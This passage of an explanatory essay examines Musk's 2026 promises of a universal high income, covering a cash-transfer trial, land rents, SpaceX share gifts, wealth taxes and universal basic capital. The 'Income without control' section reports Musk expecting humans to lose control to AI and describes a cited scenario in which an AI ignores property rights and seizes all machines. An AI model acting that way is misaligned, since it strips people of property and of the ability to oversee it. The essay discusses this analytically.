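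*Reason* is therefore right that the payments reduced work, but a fall in hours of around 5% is far from a "jobless dystopia." The most relevant result for its argument is that the payments lengthened the average spell without work by 0.8 months, from 7.8 months in the control group. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality and no significant overall effect on degrees, although supporters of cash payments often hope that people will use the security to retrain or wait for a job that suits them better. There were hints that younger recipients pursued more education.

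The effect on employment may also vary with age. Recipients under 30 were about four percentage points less likely to be employed, while OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports no statistically significant effect among those over 30. OpenResearch treats these comparisons as exploratory, so they are weak evidence that payments wouldn't affect older workers' employment.

The trial can't show what would happen under Musk's plan. Participants knew the money would stop after three years, so they had good reason to keep their jobs. A permanent $60,000 a year would be five times as much, and people would surely cut back on work more. But the trial took place in an economy with plenty of human jobs. If machines could do the work just as cheaply, it would matter much less whether people worked.

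*Reason* argues that the danger is greatest during the transition. If the checks arrived before the robots, people would work less while the economy still depended on their labor. Output would then fall as spending rose, the opposite of what Musk's inflation argument requires. Participants in the trial also spent nearly all of the money or used it to work less, rather than saving it, so there is little reason to expect a drop in velocity to hold prices down.

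### Why rents could rise anyway

Even if Musk is right about average prices, some prices could rise a lot. Suppose the average household spends 30% of its budget on rent and 70% on things that machines make. If the machine-made goods get 10% cheaper and rents rise by 23%, the average price level doesn't change. But the cost of living would rise by almost 7% for a poorer household that spends half its budget on rent.

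Pratyush Rai, who runs the AI company Merlin, disagreed with Musk on X, writing that if everyone gets a high income, everyone is "competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle."

*What Would Henry George Say?* (Dramé, 2026) traces the problem to the American economist Henry George and his book *Progress and Poverty* (1879). Robots can meet extra demand for chairs but not for land, so when incomes rise, people bid against each other for the same locations and the gain goes to the landowners. This gain is a scarcity rent, meaning income from owning something whose supply cannot easily grow.

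Dramé doesn't think this defeats the case for payments, but does think a government making them must also deal with land prices. George himself favored a citizens' dividend paid out of the rise in land values.

Scarce land doesn't necessarily mean scarce housing, though. With cheap robot labor, builders could put more apartments on each plot where the law allows it. And if nobody had to commute, people might be happy to live farther from expensive cities. These changes wouldn't create more beachfront, but they could hold down ordinary rents.

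There is also a question of whether automation pushes rents up in the first place. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, a theoretical paper from September, sets out a model with three things to consume: a good that machines make, a scarce asset such as land, and a basic resource that people can either use directly or turn into the machine-made good. The total rent on the scarce asset is

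R = (β/γ) × (W − qX)

Here W is the economy's total stock of the basic resource, q is the price of the machine-made good and X is the quantity people buy, so qX is what they spend on it. The weights β and γ reflect how much people value the scarce asset and the basic resource. (Song writes M where this version has W, but it doesn't stand for money.)

Automation lowers q. Rents rise if and only if total spending on the machine-made good falls as a result. If W is 100, the two weights are equal, and initial spending on the machine-made good is 40, then rent is 60. If the price then halves and people buy 50% more, they spend 30 and rent rises to 70. If they instead buy three times as much, they spend 60 and rent falls to 40.

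Whether cheap goods make land expensive therefore depends on how soon people have had enough of what the machines produce. In June 2026 Musk told Diamandis that AI and robots would make so much that "they'll run out of things to do for humans." If so, people would spend less and less on machine-made goods, which is when scarcity rents rise in Song's model.

Song's numbers come from simulations rather than data on actual rents. Song used AI tools extensively for the derivations and code. The model assumes competitive prices and a single scarce asset. It is useful for identifying total spending on automated goods as the thing to measure, but it can't forecast rents.

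The effect of the checks themselves is less obvious than Rai suggests. In the model, a transfer raises the price of the scarce asset only if the recipient would spend more of an extra dollar on it than the payer would. Tax-funded checks could therefore push rents up or down. Either way, two people with identical $60,000 checks would not be equally well off if one had to pay the other part of it in rent.

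## Who would own the machines: July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, Musk began to talk about giving up some of his own wealth. He said he was willing to pay trillions in tax, and later promised a share of SpaceX to every American child. He also said that humans would probably not be in control for much longer, which makes it unclear who would make these payments and who would receive them.

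### Checks, taxes and the end of money

On July 23, *The Economist* published an interview that its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, conducted with Musk at a Tesla factory in Texas. Musk said the Treasury should "issue people checks" if machines end up doing most of the work. *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) notes that Musk gave no amount, timetable, eligibility rules or source of funds. Congress would have to approve the spending.

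According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, Musk suggested that a universal high income might require large-scale redistribution and said he was fine with paying "trillions in tax." In January he had agreed with Diamandis that a universal high income wouldn't work by taxing and redistributing. The offer is less generous than it sounds, because Musk also expects money to be irrelevant in ten years. He also doesn't have trillions, as his fortune had passed $1 trillion only briefly, in June, when SpaceX first sold shares to the public.

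Kanchwala's *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'* gave a year for the end of money, and Musk kept returning to the idea. In October, Kommersant's *ИИ без гроша в кармане* (2026) reported his forecast of an "age of abundance" in which the traditional financial system loses its meaning. Prifti's *Οι προβλέψεις του Έλον Μασκ για την εποικισμό του Άρη* (2026) reported that in early December he discussed abolishing money on the podcast of Tim Pool, an American political commentator. The article's AI-generated summary gives his timescale as the next decade. He also questioned how well modern democracies work, although federal checks would need a democracy's support.

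If money really does become irrelevant, the checks would matter only during the years before that, when the risk of inflation would be greatest.

Musk's support for checks seems at odds with his job in 2025, when he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's campaign to cut federal spending. In February 2025 Trump said he was considering giving 20% of DOGE's savings to Americans. Barrington reports that the proposal would have paid up to $5,000 per taxpaying household if DOGE saved $2 trillion. It never became law, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, could not verify the claimed savings for 96% of the grants it examined. When Musk discussed each payment, the gains meant to fund it had not yet been made. The DOGE payment depended on the government spending much less, and the new checks depend on the economy producing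 much more.

The Economist takes Musk's predictions seriously, mainly because he is doing more than any other entrepreneur to shape the future. But it also says his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests" and calls him intransigent on matters outside his expertise. By that standard, his views on robots deserve more weight than his views on money.

### Income without control

Musk told Minton Beddoes that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He said that the gap between AI and humans would be larger than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge. He still thought the most likely outcome was an age in which "anyone can have anything they can think of."

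The comparison with chimpanzees gives reason to doubt that a universal high income would follow from abundance, because it shows that whoever is in control can be rich enough to share without wanting to. Humans could easily afford to give every chimpanzee a comfortable life, but chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests.

A government check has value only if the government can send it and shops will honor it, and a share only if courts enforce the owner's rights. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe two ways this could fail. They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, without help. In one scenario, such an AI ignores human property rights, takes over all the machines and sets human incomes as it likes, "potentially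 at zero." In the other, it respects human property but builds up its own much faster. People keep what they have, but the AI captures nearly all the growth, so nobody gets the high income that Musk predicts. Growiec and colleagues assume that humanity avoids a takeover, because no tax or payment would matter otherwise.

Musk could reply that people are designing AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans turned out. If developers can build an AI that wants people to flourish, loss of control and a high income are compatible, as they are in the Culture novels he admires. But he didn't explain in the interview how to build one. He said the risk is "not zero," he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to, and he had decided to "look on the bright side."

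### "Jobs have always changed"

On September 29, Musk spoke to reporters outside the White House beside Trump, who had just had lunch with technology executives. He again predicted an age of abundance and a universal high income, and said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present received, including himself. When a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job," Musk replied, "Well, jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed" (Stanciuc 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*).

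The reporter had a point, because many Americans get their health insurance through an employer. Stanciuc notes that 26.7 million people in the United States went without health insurance for all of 2025. Robot surgeons might make treatment cheaper, but an uninsured person without wages would still need somebody to pay for it.

Musk's example was the buildings once full of people who calculated bank interest by hand. Hilotin's *Elon Musk* (2026) takes him to mean that work will change while demand for human labor could stay strong during the transition. But in January, Musk had used nearly the same example to argue that companies run entirely by AI would beat the rest.

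The clerks found other work because a calculating machine could only calculate. Musk told The Economist that there will be nothing AI can't do better than humans, "apart from being human perhaps." If so, displaced workers can't find work by changing occupation, and the history of the clerks is a poor guide. Musk could be right that jobs will change for some years before they become optional. But then people who lose their jobs during those years will need an income until abundance arrives, and he didn't tell the reporter where they would get it.

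### One share for every child

On October 18, the AI company Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. Musk replied, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public." The next day he pledged to give one share of SpaceX to "every kid in America" in 2027, and added that it would be "the first of many."

*Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (Associated Press, 2026) valued Musk's pledge of SpaceX shares to American children at about $10.66 billion, based on one share for each of 73 million children at $146.03 a share. *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026) put it at roughly 1% of his SpaceX holdings. Musk didn't explain how he would deliver the shares. He would have to decide who counts as a child in America, who holds the shares until the children grow up and whether their parents can sell them.

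The gift would be enormous, but if a $146 share earned 5% a year, each child would get only about $7 a year. The share could also lose value, and SpaceX's price had already fallen 35% from its peak in June. Adults, including those who lose their jobs to AI, would get nothing.

Giving away Musk's whole fortune wouldn't change this much. It was worth about $856 billion in early November, enough for a single payment of about $2,500 to each person in the United States. The actual payment would be smaller, because selling all his shares would push down their price. To provide $60,000 a year at a 5% return, each person would need $1.2 million of capital, or about $400 trillion for the country. That is roughly twice what all American households own today. A universal high income therefore needs a claim on far more capital than now exists, most of which people or machines would have to build first.

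The gift would barely affect who runs SpaceX either. A child with one share would have no real say, because Musk has more than 80% of the votes. He told The Economist he needs them to make sure the company pursues a colony on Mars, even at the expense of short-term profits.

The economist Gabriel Zucman, of the University of California, Berkeley, replied that Americans don't need grand promises of generosity. "They need billionaires to pay their fair share," he said, according to Common Dreams' *Top Economist Says Elon Musk Needs to 'Pay More Taxes'* (2026). Zucman is best known for proposing that billionaires pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. For Musk, that would be about $17 billion a year, more than the entire pledge. He would also be required to pay it, whereas he can change his mind about a gift. But $17 billion is only about $50 per American, so funding a high income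 for everyone would require taxing the profits of the whole automated economy, not just a few very rich people.

### Taxes, shares or new money

Suppose one person in a group of ten owns all the machines, which earn $1 million a year, and the other nine earn nothing. The group could tax the owner's profits, take over some of the machines or create new money. The table shows what each person could then buy in a year, at the original prices:

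| Policy | The owner | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A 60% tax on profits, paid out equally | $460,000 | $60,000 |
| Everyone jointly owns 60% of the machines | $460,000 | $60,000 |
| $60,000 each in new money, with no growth in output | $662,500 | $37,500 |

In the last row, people have $1.6 million to spend on $1 million of output, so prices rise by 60% and each $60,000 check buys only what $37,500 did before. The owner still loses about a third of what the profits used to buy, through inflation rather than tax. The checks would keep their full value only if output also grew by 60%, which is the case Musk has in mind.

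The tax and joint ownership give everyone the same income but leave different people in charge of the machines. Under the tax, the owners keep all the machines and can move them abroad, understate their value or lobby for a lower rate. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to press for payments that grow more slowly than profits. Marinescu's fear that the winners from AI will one day refuse to pay is also more serious if they still own everything.

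Universal basic capital means giving everyone shares in productive assets, in place of or alongside cash payments. One of the main arguments for it is that payments from the shares would rise automatically with profits, whereas a government has to keep raising a fixed basic income. Growiec and colleagues also cite an argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that the shares are a form of insurance. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should become valuable just as wages fall. If AI disappoints, they won't be worth much, but people will still have their jobs.

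But somebody first has to give up the shares. A government could buy them with tax revenue or require large companies to hand over part of their stock. People who receive shares might also sell them. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply because they needed cash immediately. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that nobody should be able to transfer their stake or accumulate other people's. Alaskans already receive a dividend from the state's oil fund but have no share to sell. Giving shares "directly to the public", as Musk advises, would be riskier than a fund unless sales were restricted.

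*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) summarizes the positions of two of Musk's main rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough, and favors giving people a stake in AI through public wealth funds or "universal basic compute," a share of computing power. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, many workers will probably need long-term support such as a basic income, which could be funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

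### Who would collect the profits?

Sharing the profits of AI requires knowing who will earn them. Two theoretical papers from 2026 give nearly opposite answers.

Growiec and colleagues start from a simple description of production:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output, K is physical capital (including robots and computers), H is human thinking and AI is software. Production requires both physical capital and thinking, because a robot can't work without instructions, which in turn require a machine to carry them out. Today the thinking also requires people, but with transformative AI, software can replace them.

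Suppose there are 100 robots, each needing one controller, and software can supply 1,000 controllers. Another robot would increase output but another controller would not, so the income goes to the owners of the robots. In the long run, physical capital's share of income approaches 100%, while the shares of labor and AI software approach zero. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a tax on AI use would eventually raise almost nothing. Only policies aimed at robots and computers would keep reducing inequality, through either universal basic capital or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with its profits.

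Their framework predicts the direction of changes but not how large they will be. It also assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes, which may not hold if a few companies control the best AI.

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, assumes they do have such control. Competitors can copy robots and computers, which drives down the return on them. The lasting profit goes to whoever owns the AI model and can charge more than it costs to run. Wossnig sets this profit at about an eighth of total output and says it could grow to a quarter or even half. His assumption applies to a mature industry, since the leading AI companies were still losing money when he wrote in June.

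Wossnig simulates 2,000 households as machines go from doing half of all tasks to about 95%. Some households consistently earn better returns than others, so wealth concentrates. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all households have equal wealth and approaches 1 when one household has it all. Without any government, it settles at 0.63. An income tax that funds a basic income lowers it only to 0.58, but a 2% annual wealth tax lowers it to 0.15, even though some of the rich avoid the tax or move assets abroad.

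The wealth tax does so well partly because households pay some of it in shares, which gradually increases public ownership. Wossnig calls the size of the effect an upper bound, because the state takes the shares at their accounting value and share prices don't react. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to basic income, because a household that spends its whole payment on food and rent is better off but no wealthier. In the same simulation, governments that relied on a 15% income tax to fund a promised universal income ran up explosive debts, even when they owned shares.

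The papers' disagreement matters to anyone choosing what to tax or own. Growiec and colleagues are right about where the profits will go if chips and robots stay scarce while good AI models become plentiful. Wossnig is right if a few companies keep a lead in AI models and hardware becomes a commodity. A fund with shares across the economy would do reasonably well in either case. The value of one share of SpaceX depends on a single company, although that company develops AI as well as rockets.

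Wossnig's results also depend on where the owners live. A country such as Britain, which mostly uses foreign AI, would pay for it through license fees that its ordinary company taxes largely don't cover. Foreigners would gradually come to own about 70% of the capital in Britain, and a wealth tax on British residents wouldn't apply to them. Britain would have to tax the revenue that AI companies earn there, or tax the license fees as they leave the country.

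Musk promised better medical care to "everyone in the world," but the checks he proposes would come from the US Treasury, and his SpaceX shares would go to American children. Someone in Britain or Kenya who loses a job to American AI would have no claim to the checks or the shares. Growiec and colleagues cite the view that full automation would require a globally run basic income, but there is no world government to collect the taxes or send the payments.
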